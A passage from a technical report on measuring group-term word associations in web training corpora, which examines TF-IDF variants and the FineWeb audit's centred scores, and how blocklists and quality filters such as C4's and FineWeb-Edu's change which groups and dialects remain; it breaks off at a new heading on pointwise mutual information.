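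None of these indexes produces an association score, so the auditor still has to retrieve the pages for each group term and count the words on them. Reading through a sample is easier for a term as common as "man", but an index is more useful for rare terms. An index of all of FineWeb would let an auditor retrieve every page that contains "non-binary", about 1,500 times as many as the sample provides.

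## How TF-IDF scores the words around a group term

TF-IDF reduces the weight of words that are common on almost any set of web pages, such as "new", "time" and "people". Without it, the lists of the most frequent words on the pages for each group term would look much the same. TF-IDF comes from research on document search, and an auditor who borrows it has to decide how to average the scores and what to compare the averages with. Both decisions affect which words end up on a group's list.

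### Specificity in document search

*A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972) introduced the idea behind the IDF half of the formula. Search systems of the time described each document by a set of index terms and looked for documents whose terms matched a request. Indexers judged a term's specificity by its meaning, so "tea" was more specific than "beverage". Spärck Jones proposed measuring specificity by use, so that a term is more specific if it applies to fewer documents. A term with a precise meaning can still be useless for telling documents apart if too many documents share it. In one of the paper's test collections, on information science, the most frequent term was "index".

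Deleting the frequent terms from requests made searches worse. About half the terms in a typical request were very frequent, and many relevant documents matched a request only on those terms. In the information science collection, deleting them lowered the maximum share of relevant documents a search could find from 75% to 25%. Spärck Jones therefore kept the frequent terms and gave them less weight.

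The original weight of a term was f(N) − f(n) + 1, where N is the number of documents in the collection, n is the number that contain the term, and f is the logarithm to base 2, rounded up to a whole number. In a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 gets 8 − 7 + 1 = 2, and a term found in three gets 8 − 2 + 1 = 7. The system added up the weights of the terms that a document shared with the request and ranked the documents by the total. This weighting improved results on all three test collections, by as much as researchers had achieved with carefully built thesauri.

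Later researchers dropped the rounding and used log(N/n), the inverse document frequency or IDF. Robertson explains in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* why a logarithm makes sense. Suppose "dating" is in one document in 20 and "jewish" is in one in 50. If the words occur independently, one document in 1,000 contains both, and ln 20 + ln 50 = ln 1,000. Adding the two weights therefore gives the same result as treating the pair as a single term.

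This argument is weak in a bias audit because the auditor scores one word at a time and never adds the weights of different words. It also assumes that words occur independently, which is a strange assumption when the goal is to find words that don't. Robertson reviewed several attempts to derive IDF from information theory and found them problematic. He thinks a probabilistic model of search justifies it better, but that model estimates whether a document is relevant to a request, and an audit has no request. (Replacing "relevant" with "contains the group term" turns the model's weight into a log-odds ratio, one of the alternatives to TF-IDF.) In an audit, IDF is a convenient way to rank common words lower, but the theory that supports it in search doesn't apply.

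### From one document to a group

IDF depends only on the collection, so a word has the same IDF in every document. The other half of the formula, term frequency or TF, measures how prominent the word is in a particular document. Some researchers were already weighting terms by their frequency within a document in the 1960s. Spärck Jones treated this as a separate property, which indicates what the document is about but not how well the term distinguishes it from others. Later systems multiplied the two. In one common form, the score of word w in document d is:

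TF-IDF(w, d) = (occurrences of w in d ÷ number of words in d) × ln(N ÷ n)

TF-IDF scores a word separately in each document, but an auditor wants a single score for the word for each group. The usual solution is the mean TF-IDF, which averages the word's TF-IDF over all documents that contain the group term, counting zero for documents without the word.

In an invented collection of 10,000 documents, "dating" occurs in 500, so its IDF is ln 20, or about 3.00. Group term A appears in 100 documents. "Dating" makes up 20% of the words in 10 of them and doesn't occur in the other 90. Each of the 10 scores 0.20 × 3.00 = 0.60, so the mean over all 100 is 0.060. Group term B appears in another 100 documents. "Dating" makes up 1% of the words in 50 of them and doesn't occur in the other 50. Each of the first 50 scores 0.01 × 3.00 = 0.030, so the mean over all 100 is 0.015.

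Group A therefore scores four times as high as group B, although only a fifth as many of its documents use the word. Nine in ten of group A's documents never mention dating, and the rest could all be lists of links from dating sites, so the higher mean doesn't show that people often bring up dating when they write about group A. The same mean can result from many documents using a word a little or a few using it constantly.

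The factor of 3.00 is the same for both groups, so it cancels in the comparison. The ratio of four comes entirely from the average share of words, which is 2% for A and 0.5% for B. With this version of the formula, IDF cannot create or hide a difference between two groups' use of the same word. It affects only how different words rank within one group's list.

"Specificity" has two meanings here. For Spärck Jones in 1972, it was a property of a word in a collection, with no reference to any group. Penedo and colleagues use TF-IDF for "specificity with respect to the terms for the different subgroups", meaning that a word belongs more to one group's pages than to another's. A word can be specific in her sense and still be equally common around every religion. To find words specific to a group, the auditor has to compare the groups' averages, a separate step that the TF-IDF formula doesn't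 include.

### Variants of the formula

TF-IDF is a family of formulas, and search engineers choose among them by testing which one finds the most relevant documents. Auditors have no such test, but their choice of formula still matters. In the "dating" example, suppose every document has 200 words, so that "dating" occurs 40 times in each of A's ten documents and twice in each of B's fifty. For simplicity, suppose also that every other word in these documents occurs once and has the same IDF as "dating".

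| Measure of frequency | Mean for A | Mean for B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of occurrences | 12.0 | 3.0 | A, by a factor of 4 |
| Share of the document's words | 0.060 | 0.015 | A, by a factor of 4 |
| Number of occurrences, with each document scaled to length 1 | 0.095 | 0.070 | A, by a factor of 1.4 |
| 1 + ln(number of occurrences) | 1.4 | 2.5 | B, by a factor of 1.8 |
| 1 if the word is present, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 1.50 | B, by a factor of 5 |

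Raw counts favour long documents, which have room for more repetitions. Dividing by the number of words corrects for this. L2 normalization also corrects for it, by scaling each document's scores to length 1. The program divides each score by the square root of the sum of all the squared scores in the document. No word can then score more than 1, which limits the influence of pages that repeat a word many times. "Dating" scores 40/√(40² + 160) = 0.95 in each of A's ten documents and 2/√(2² + 198) = 0.14 in each of B's fifty. It occurs 20 times as often in each of A's documents but scores only about seven times as high.

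The last two rows of the table reverse the result because they give little or no weight to repetition. All five rows are valid, but they measure different things, and those at the bottom are better suited than those at the top to an auditor who wants to know how widespread an association is.

The IDF part also has variants. Under the plain formula, a word found in every document has an IDF of ln 1 = 0 and disappears from the results. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoothed version, ln((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1, which never falls below 1. In a collection of 10,000 documents, smoothing raises the IDF of a word found in half of them from 0.69 to 1.69, and the IDF of a word found in only one from 9.21 to 9.52. Common words gain much more, so an auditor who uses smoothing will see more words like "just" and "time" in the results.

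Robertson describes another kind of smoothing, which adds 0.5 to each count in the probabilistic model. When nobody knows which documents are relevant, the model's weight for a word reduces to ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). This is 2.94 for "dating", close to the plain IDF of 3.00, but it is negative for any word found in more than half the documents. If an auditor averaged scores based on this weight, such a word would score lower the more a group's pages used it.

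The collection used to count N and n can matter even more. If the auditor computes IDF separately on each group's documents, "dating" has an IDF of ln 10 = 2.30 for A, where it appears in 10 of 100 documents, and ln 2 = 0.69 for B, where it appears in 50 of 100. A's mean is then 0.046 and B's is 0.0035, so A scores 13 times as high instead of four times. This method gives a word less weight when it is widespread in a group's documents, the opposite of what an auditor would want. Computing IDF once, on the whole sample, is safer.

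Finally, an auditor can pool a group's documents instead of averaging over them. Rinki and colleagues had a language model write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies in ten South Asian languages for 48 identities, such as a single Muslim woman with no children. They combined all the text for each identity and task into one document, giving 144 documents. They then added up the scores of the words on a list of 923 terms drawn from research on bias in South Asia. Pooling works well enough for short answers to the same prompt, but on the web a single very long page could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Pooling also makes smoothing essential. If the FineWeb team had pooled its pages into eleven documents, one for each group term, almost every ordinary word would have occurred in all eleven and had an unsmoothed IDF of zero.

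### An earlier use on a model's output

Hugging Face had already used averaged TF-IDF in 2023 to look for bias in the output of IDEFICS, a model that takes images and text as input and writes text. The testers showed it pictures of people and asked it to describe each person's appearance and then write a résumé, a dating profile or the opening of a news article about the person's arrest. Some pictures were photographs labelled by race, gender and age, and others were portraits generated by computer from prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender.

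For each prompt, the testers computed IDF over the pooled responses. They averaged the TF-IDF scores over the responses for each gender or ethnicity, then sorted the words by the variance of these averages, so that words whose scores differed most between groups came first. "Theft" appeared more often in the arrest articles for people labelled East Asian, Indian, Black or Southeast Asian than in those for people labelled White or Middle Eastern. In the résumés for one set of images, "financial" and "software" appeared more often for men.

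This setting suits the method much better than web text does. Every response answers the same prompt, so a difference in vocabulary probably relates to the person in the picture. The group label comes with the image, so the testers didn't need to search for group terms. Web pages containing "jewish" and those containing "atheist", by contrast, may differ in topic, length, age and purpose, and any of these can change the averages.

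Sorting by variance identifies the words that differ between groups, but not which group accounts for the difference. The FineWeb audit instead lists words separately for each group, which requires a score for each word in each group.

### The centred score in FineWeb

The FineWeb tables list two numbers for each word and group term. The column headed by the term alone, such as "jewish", contains the word's mean TF-IDF. The "jewish+" column contains that mean minus an average, which this report calls the centred score. Penedo and colleagues sort each table by the centred score, so it determines which words they describe as associated with a group.

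The row for "dating" shows that the subtracted average is the mean of all six religion terms. That mean is 0.143, and subtracting it gives the printed values to within rounding. The last column gives the result if "atheist" is left out and the mean of the other five terms, 0.169, is subtracted instead.

| Group term | Mean TF-IDF of "dating" | Minus 0.143 | Printed "+" value | Without "atheist" |
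|---|---|---|---|---|
| "jewish" | 0.212 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.043 |
| "christian" | 0.192 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| "muslim" | 0.164 | 0.021 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| "hindu" | 0.146 | 0.003 | 0.004 | −0.023 |
| "buddhist" | 0.133 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.036 |
| "atheist" | 0.009 | −0.134 | −0.134 | |

The same calculation works for the other categories. The word "man" has means of 0.046, 0.019 and 0.007 for the three gender terms. Subtracting their average, 0.024, gives the printed values of 0.022, −0.005 and −0.017. The average includes the group term being compared. If Penedo and colleagues had compared "jewish" with the average of only the other five religions, its score for "dating" would have been 0.083.

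The paper describes a different calculation. Its fourth step subtracts "the average TF-IDF of all other words they co-occur with", and the captions also mention a mean over all words. Taken literally, this means averaging down the "jewish" column, over the whole vocabulary, instead of across the "dating" row, over the six religions.

The average cannot be taken over the vocabulary, because that would give a single figure for each group term, and the gap between the two columns would then be the same for every word. For "atheist", the gap is 0.023 for "god", 0.013 for "religion" and 0.143 for "dating". The gap for "dating" is also larger than the highest mean TF-IDF printed for "atheist", 0.095, and an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. The most likely explanation is loose wording, since the program subtracts an average from the score of every word, and someone could easily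 describe that as an average over all words.

The published lists contain words that are more prominent for one group than for the others in its category, regardless of how prominent they are across the category. A reader who trusts the description would wrongly expect each list to begin with the words most prominent on that group's pages. The mean TF-IDF over a vocabulary made up mostly of misspellings and rare strings would be close to zero, so subtracting it would change almost nothing. The top word for "hindu" would then be "dating" (0.146), ahead of "hindu" (0.129). In the published table, "dating" is eleventh, with a centred score of 0.004.

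### How the other terms affect a group's score

Because the average covers only the terms on the auditor's list, a group's score can change even if the pages that mention the group stay the same. In the published table for "muslim", "dating" comes second, behind only "muslim" itself. If Penedo and colleagues had left "atheist" off their list, "dating" would have had a negative score for "muslim" and dropped out of that table, as well as the table for "hindu". If they had left out "jewish" instead, the mean for "dating" would have been 0.129, and the word would have entered the table for "buddhist" with a score of 0.004.

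Dropping a term with score x from a category of k terms with mean m changes the mean by (m − x)/(k − 1). Dropping "atheist" raises the mean by (0.143 − 0.009)/5 = 0.027, so every other centred score in the row falls by that amount. The effect is large when the category is small or the dropped term's score is far from the mean. Both conditions hold here, since the category has only six terms and "atheist" alone accounts for about 70% of the variance in the row.

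Including atheists in the comparison can be useful, because their low score for "dating" suggests that dating pages sort people by religion and seldom offer atheism as an option. But when one term's score is far from the rest, the other five look more alike than they are, and a positive score may only reflect the low score for atheists. For "dating", "Muslim" is below the average of the five religions but above the average of all six terms. An auditor could report both comparisons.

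Each term also counts equally in the average, however few pages its scores are based on. In the gender category, "non-binary" has the same influence as "man". The word "women" has a mean TF-IDF of 0.031 for "woman", 0.011 for "man" and 0.044 for "non-binary", so its centred score for "woman" is only about 0.002. It would be 0.010 if the category contained just "man" and "woman". The scores for "non-binary" are the least certain of the three, and any error in them also affects the other two terms. If a word's score for "non-binary" is too high by 0.006, its centred scores for "man" and "woman" are both too low by 0.002.

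With only two terms, a word with mean scores x and y has centred scores (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2, which are equal in size and opposite in sign. "Children" has a mean of 0.016 for "young" and 0.007 for "old", and the printed centred scores are 0.005 and −0.005. The age tables therefore contain only one independent number per word. The centred scores cannot show whether "children" is unusually common on pages containing "young" or unusually rare on pages containing "old".

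In every category, the centred scores in a row add up to zero, so an association that all the groups share disappears. If "dating" had a mean of 0.200 for all six religion terms, every centred score would be zero and the word would appear on none of the lists, even if it were a hundred times rarer on ordinary pages. Something like this happens to "singles" in the table for "muslim". Its mean of 0.065 is the third highest printed for that term, but the average over the six terms is 0.070, so "singles" isn't on the list, while "sex" is on it with a mean of 0.020. To find shared associations, an auditor would have to subtract the word's mean over the whole sample instead, or over pages that contain none of the group terms.

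Keeping only positive scores also hides large negative ones. In the "dating" row, the score furthest from zero is −0.134 for "atheist", but the "atheist" list omits it, and readers can find it only in the side columns of the other religions' tables. Because each row adds up to zero, any word whose means differ at all has a positive score for at least one term, so this filter removes less than it seems to. The published tables are short because they stop at 0.001, the smallest positive number they can show.

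Subtracting the category average also favours words with high scores everywhere. "Dating" has a centred score of 0.069 for "jewish", where its mean is 1.5 times the category average. "Indian" has a centred score of only 0.026 for "hindu", although its mean there is more than three times the category average. Ranking words by ratio would put "indian" well ahead. Scores such as PMI and the log-odds ratio are based on ratios, so they can give quite different lists for the same pages.

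### What a replication would need

Penedo and colleagues don't state which variant of TF-IDF they used. In their appendix, they give no formula for term frequency or IDF, don't name the collection on which they computed IDF, and don't explain how they combined the scores of many documents into one. Someone who ran the five steps on another corpus therefore couldn't tell whether their scores were comparable with the published ones.

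The team must have corrected for document length in some way, because raw counts don't fit the scores in the tables. Every page in the set for "buddhist" contains the word at least once, so with raw counts its mean TF-IDF would be at least as high as its IDF. The printed mean is 0.169. A plain IDF that low would require "buddhist" to be on more than 80% of the pages in the sample, and a smoothed IDF is never below 1. The team also can't have computed a plain IDF separately on each group's pages, because "hindu" is on every page in its own set. Its IDF and mean TF-IDF would then be zero, but the printed mean is 0.129.

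Averaging over documents fits the printed scores better than pooling the documents and scaling the result to length 1. With pooling, the squared scores would have to add up to 1. The highest score printed for "man" is 0.046, for the word "man" itself, and it would take more than 470 words with scores that high to reach 1. Common words such as "said" and "time" score less than half as high.

It is harder to tell whether the team divided by the number of words or scaled each document to length 1. If "dating" is on 1% of the sample's pages, its smoothed IDF is 5.6. If the team divided by the number of words, a mean score of 0.212 for "dating" on pages containing "jewish" implies that it makes up 3.8% of the words on the average such page, including pages about history, food and politics. If the team scaled to length 1, the same mean could come from a quarter of the pages scoring 0.85 each. No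 page can score above 1 with this scaling, so at least 21% of the pages containing "jewish" would have to contain "dating". That is still remarkably high, but it seems more believable than "dating" making up one word in 26.

The paper links to code for building FineWeb and running the benchmarks, but lists none for the bias audit. *FineWebBiasAnalyses*, a repository by the Hugging Face user meg, contains a notebook called "fineweb_bias_eval". One of its change notes mentions "loading tfidfvectorizer", which almost certainly refers to TfidfVectorizer, the TF-IDF tool in the Python library scikit-learn. By default, this tool uses the same smoothed IDF as Rinki and colleagues and scales each document's vector to length 1, which would fit the tables.

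The audit can't have used only the tool's default settings, because they would have split "non-binary" at the hyphen. The change notes don't record the settings or the average that the program subtracts. The arithmetic of the tables is good evidence of which average it was. Anyone who wants to compare a new corpus with FineWeb should take the other choices from the notebook, or rerun the audit on both corpora with the same stated choices.

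## What the audit found in FineWeb and how filtering changes such results

Penedo and colleagues published a table of scores for each group term in FineWeb. These are some of the words that stand out:

| Group term | Word | Mean TF-IDF | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | "god" | 0.018 | +0.007 |
| "man" | "police" | 0.014 | +0.004 |
| "woman" | "said" | 0.022 | +0.004 |
| "woman" | "police" | 0.012 | +0.003 |
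| "non-binary" | "gender" | 0.068 | +0.044 |
| "non-binary" | "trans" | 0.055 | +0.037 |
| "jewish" | "singles" | 0.110 | +0.041 |
| "buddhist" | "singles" | 0.085 | +0.015 |
| "muslim" | "sex" | 0.020 | +0.007 |
| "atheist" | "god" | 0.080 | +0.057 |
| "young" | "children" | 0.016 | +0.005 |
| "young" | "women" | 0.011 | +0.003 |
| "old" | "just" | 0.019 | +0.002 |

### Gender and age

Most of the contrast in the gender category is between "non-binary" and the other two terms. "Police" stands out for both "man" and "woman" because its mean for "non-binary" is only 0.003. If the category had contained just "man" and "woman", the centred scores for "police" would have been +0.001 and −0.001. "Said", with a mean of 0.022 for both, would not have appeared on either list. "God" would still have leaned towards "man" (+0.003) and "dating" towards "woman" (also +0.003, from means of 0.015 for "woman"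 and 0.009 for "man").

The words around "non-binary" mostly come from discussions of gender identity. The list includes "gender" and "trans", followed by "transgender" and "queer", while "said", a common word in news reports, has only half the mean score it has for "man" or "woman". Few of these pages seem to be ordinary stories in which somebody happens to be non-binary. Writers may use the word mainly when gender is the subject, so the scores reflect when writers mention non-binary people more than what they think of them.

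In the age category, Penedo and colleagues expected to find "young" near words like "children" and "school". They connect the word's association with "women" to a tendency in English-speaking societies "to infantilize women".

A centred score of 0.003 is weak evidence that the text infantilizes women. The mean score for "women" is 0.011 on pages containing "young" and 0.006 on pages containing "old", a ratio of about 1.8. Some of this difference arises because "young" describes people more often than "old" does. The same ratio is 1.3 for "people" and 1.4 for "family", so this doesn't fully explain the higher ratio for "women". But infantilizing women means treating adults as children, and the same score could come from articles about young women in sport or from advice on young children that mentions their mothers.

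A better test would divide the count of "young women" by the count of "women", and the count of "young men" by the count of "men". A much higher share for women would support the claim that writers dwell on women's youth. Someone would still have to read the passages to find out whether they belittle women.

### Where the dating words come from

In the religion category, "singles" has a mean between 0.065 and 0.110 for all five faiths, but 0.002 for "atheist". "Dating", "online", "site", "personals", "chat" and "meet" follow the same pattern. Penedo and colleagues associate these words with online intimacy and give "christian dating" and "jewish singles" as examples.

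Dating sites are a much more likely source of words like "singles" and "personals" than prose about believers. People who write about the love lives of Jews or Hindus have little reason to use "personals" or "site", but they would often use "love". If believers' relationships were a popular subject, "love" should fall along with "singles" on the pages about atheists. But the mean for "love" hardly varies, at 0.017 for "christian", 0.014 for "jewish", and 0.013 for both "muslim" and "atheist". The words that fall are the ones a company would use to advertise a dating service. "Free" and "100" are also on several of the lists, perhaps from the phrase "100% free".

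These dating pages could easily have survived FineWeb's filters, because the blocklist covers adult sites and may not include a Christian dating service. Bare lists of links were probably removed, since the team dropped pages where 12% or less of the lines end in punctuation or where at least two thirds of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. The remaining pages are more likely to be promotional ones that repeat "jewish singles" in full sentences to rank higher in search results. Commercial pages may also explain why "essay" stands out for "hindu" (0.017, +0.007), since many sites sell essays to students.

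Dating pages may also affect the scores of other words. The mean score for "god" is 0.080 for "atheist" and 0.026 for "christian", and even "church" scores higher for "atheist" (0.027 against 0.016). People seldom use "atheist" outside arguments about belief, whereas "christian" also appears on pages about schools, celebrities and dating. If the team scaled each document's TF-IDF vector to length 1, as seems likely, repeating "dating" dozens of times on a page would lower that page's score for "god". The dating pages would then make the other pages about Christians look less religious than they are.

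Nobody has published an inspection of the pages, but it would not take long. An auditor could draw 100 random pages that contain both "jewish" and "dating" and sort them into dating sites, other pages with dating adverts, and articles or discussions about relationships. FineWeb stores each page's web address, so the auditor could also count how many sites the pages come from. The auditor could then remove the dating sites and run the audit again. If those sites are the source, the mean for "dating" should fall from 0.212 towards the 0.009 found for "atheist". If it stays high, people do write more about Jewish dating than about atheist dating.

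Software can help find such pages in a large corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. They had a large language model label sample pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. Format matters here because an advert and an essay can both be about Jewish relationships. Automatic clustering, which Penedo and colleagues used to map FineWeb's topics, seems less suitable. When Wettig and colleagues tried it, the clusters matched their topic labels much more closely than their format labels, with overlaps of 0.46 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

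### Are the associations strong?

Penedo and colleagues conclude that the biases in all three categories "are not strong", although they single out religion as the most skewed. They set no threshold for a strong bias, and TF-IDF has no natural one. One possible reference point is the group term's own score, since the term by definition appears on every page in its set.

| Group term | Its own centred score | Highest centred score of another word | Ratio |
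|---|---|---|---|
| "christian" | 0.049 | "dating", 0.049 | 1.0 |
| "atheist" | 0.078 | "god", 0.057 | 0.7 |
| "non-binary" | 0.061 | "gender", 0.044 | 0.7 |
| "man" | 0.022 | "god", 0.007 | 0.3 |
| "young" | 0.016 | "children", 0.005 | 0.3 |
| "old" | 0.012 | "just", 0.002 | 0.2 |

"Dating" distinguishes pages containing "christian" from other pages as much as "christian" itself does, and it is hard to see how a co-occurrence could be much stronger. "Not strong" reasonably describes the results for age and for men and women, but not those for religion or "non-binary". The religion scores are strong evidence about which pages are in the corpus, but weak evidence about what anyone believes about Christians or Jews.

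### What selecting educational pages changed

Penedo and colleagues also ran the audit on FineWeb-Edu, the subset that a classifier selected for its usefulness in schools, but they describe the results only in words. "Man" is still near "god", and slightly associated with "war", "great" and "king". "Woman" is now associated with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family". They consider these associations less related to intimacy than those in FineWeb, and closer to what they would expect from educational text on history and health.

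The change fits the dating-site explanation, because a page advertising Jewish singles has no educational value. But the appendix doesn't list any of the words associated with religion in FineWeb-Edu, so readers can't check whether "singles" disappeared from those lists or moved down. They also can't tell how strongly "woman" is associated with "pregnancy".

A filter can change a group's word associations just by changing the mix of topics on the pages that mention the group. A word's mean TF-IDF for a group is the average of its means for each topic, weighted by the topic's share of the group's pages. Suppose that, among pages containing "woman", "pregnancy" averages 0.040 on health pages and 0.001 on the rest. If health pages are 5% of the total, the overall mean is 0.05 × 0.040 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.003. If a filter raises their share to 25%, the mean rises to 0.25 × 0.040 + 0.75 × 0.001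 = 0.011, almost four times as high, even though the averages for health pages and other pages are unchanged.

The mix of topics and formats also accounts for much of the educational filter's effect on model performance. Wettig and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters and measured their average accuracy on nine benchmarks. Selecting pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised accuracy from 51.6% to 54.2%. Matching only the classifier's mix of topics and formats, without using its scores to choose individual pages, kept up to 84% of the gain. An auditor could use the same method by sampling FineWeb to match the topics and formats of FineWeb-Edu, then comparing the scores for "woman" in the two samples. If "pregnancy" scored the same in both, the change in its score would come from the mix. Any remaining difference would come from which pages the classifier prefers within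 a topic.

The published results suggest that the filter replaced one set of associations with another, but it is unknown whether the new ones are weaker. Most people would rather have a model learn about women from health pages than from dating adverts. Many of the new pairings also have innocent explanations, since most monarchs in history books are men and most pregnant people are women. But kings and wars for men, and motherhood and illness for women, are closer to a familiar stereotype than "police" and "said" are, so someone worried about skewed associations could reasonably prefer FineWeb.

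The FineWeb paper also measures how well models trained on each corpus predict text from various sources, using perplexity, which is higher when the prediction is worse. Perplexity was higher for the FineWeb-Edu models by 26% on ordinary Common Crawl pages and by 14% to 32% on nine sources from the "manosphere", a group of online communities known for misogyny. These models are worse at predicting most informal web text, so the manosphere result doesn't show that the classifier removed misogynist text in particular. The increase for tweets was much larger, from 99 to 192 for tweets in the "white" category and from 247 to 575 for tweets in African American English, so the filter widened an already large gap between the dialects.

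Even if a difference between groups disappears, the result may not be an improvement. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. For paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab", they calculated the share of emotionally charged words that were positive.

| Source | "Jewish" | "Arab" | Gap (percentage points) |
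|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| New York Times | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 |
| Al Jazeera | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 |

A developer who wanted to close the gap could train only on Al Jazeera, but the text around both groups would then be far more negative. A centred score would not show this, because it removes whatever the groups have in common. The size of the gap also depends on the list of charged words. The gap for the whole corpus was only 1.4 points with one other list and 2.0 points with another.

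### Whom C4's blocklist removed

Many developers filter text to remove harmful content. The best-known example is C4, whose makers dropped every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting such words. The list includes slurs and "porn", but also "sex".

To find out what the blocklist removed, Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without it. The rebuilt version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist therefore removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained. Long pages have more words that could match the list, so the blocklist is more likely to remove a long article than a short advert.

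Dodge and colleagues then grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

They also searched for 22 sets of identity words and calculated which were most likely to lead to removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", ranked highest. The team read a random sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, so the blocklist often worked as intended, but it also deleted ordinary text about gay people.

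The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English. The exact figures are uncertain because the team identified dialects with a model trained on 60 million tweets, which may misjudge longer and more formal text. But such errors would not easily explain a gap between 42% and 6.2%, especially as the blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in more recent corpora too.

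A blocklist like this can make the results of an association audit look misleadingly good. No page in C4 contains the word "sex", so its score is zero for every group, and an auditor would not find the link between "muslim" and "sex" that appears in FineWeb. The auditor could not tell from that zero how the remaining pages portray Muslims. Penedo and colleagues can't have used the same list for FineWeb, because "sex" appears in their tables.

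### Which people other filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (AAAI 2026), Stranisci and Hardmeier asked whether newer filters do better. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight types, including blocklists of words or web addresses, toxicity classifiers and human review. Many recent reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention such a filter, and others describe one too vaguely for outsiders to test.

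Stranisci and Hardmeier then tried seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl text from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They matched people's names in the text with Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. They classed people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as "post-colonial". The average sample had 128,000 mentions, two thirds of them of Western men. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that the filters removed.

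| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
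| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful text, and each removed text about one of the two groups of women at the highest rate. Pornography is part of the reason. The occupation that these filters removed most often among Western women was "pornographic actor", which isn't among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. For men, the occupations in the removed text were about the same as in the rest. Word lists also match harmless phrases. One of the five most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of hate speech terms, was "married to", which is likely to turn up in biographies.

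Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. The direction is clear, but the effect is small. By the rates in the table, C4's blocklist lowers women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The last two filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a corpus of pages shared on Reddit, remove far more text, and disproportionately text about men. The OpenWebText filter raises women's share to 24.7%. A developer who combined a harm filter with one of these could well end up with a larger share of mentions of women than in the raw text.

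Filtering for quality kept most of the harmful text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after either filter. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects for educational content instead and might do better, but educational pages could also contain harmful text, so this needs to be checked.

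The study covers only people who have an entry in Wikidata, so it can't show what happens to text about unnamed women or about groups as a whole. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) partly filled this gap by also searching for words for gender and nationality. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, C4's blocklist flagged 61% of those about women and 47% of those about men, and 77% of those about transgender people compared with 49% for cisgender people. These rates are much higher than in the earlier study because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't give the chance that a filter will remove a typical sentence about a woman. If the other filters seldom flag sentences about some group, the blocklist's rate for that group will automatically be high.

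In this study, the blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, which may have an explanation like that of the dating words. With a rate that high, many of the sentences probably come from similar pages, perhaps pornographic ones. Reading a few dozen would show whether they do.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. This share would probably be lower for flagged text in general, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and other automatic systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the judgements.

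None of these studies of harm filters measured how removing pages changes the words associated with a group. An auditor could do so by scoring both the pages a filter discards and those it keeps, and could also report how many pages each group term lost. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) offers a way to examine the pages that remain in FineWeb-Edu after filtering. It labels the passages of about 15 million documents with 16,790 concepts covering their subject, tone and purpose, so an auditor could look up what kinds of passages put "woman" near "cancer". The auditor would also need to check the labels, because they count as successful if a language model rates them at least 2 out of 5. The tone label "matter-of-fact" applies to 84% of passages, so it does little to distinguish them.

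## Other scores for the same text

Penedo and colleagues subtracted one average TF-IDF from another. Auditors of other corpora have taken ratios, corrected for chance or measured the tone of the text, and these methods can put different words at the top of a group's list. We can compare them using the invented collection from the TF-IDF example, which has 10,000 documents, 500 of which contain "dating". Groups A and B have 100 documents each. "Dating" makes up 20% of the words in ten of A's documents and 1% of the words in 50 of B's, so A's mean TF-IDF for the word is four times B's.

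### Pointwise mutual information

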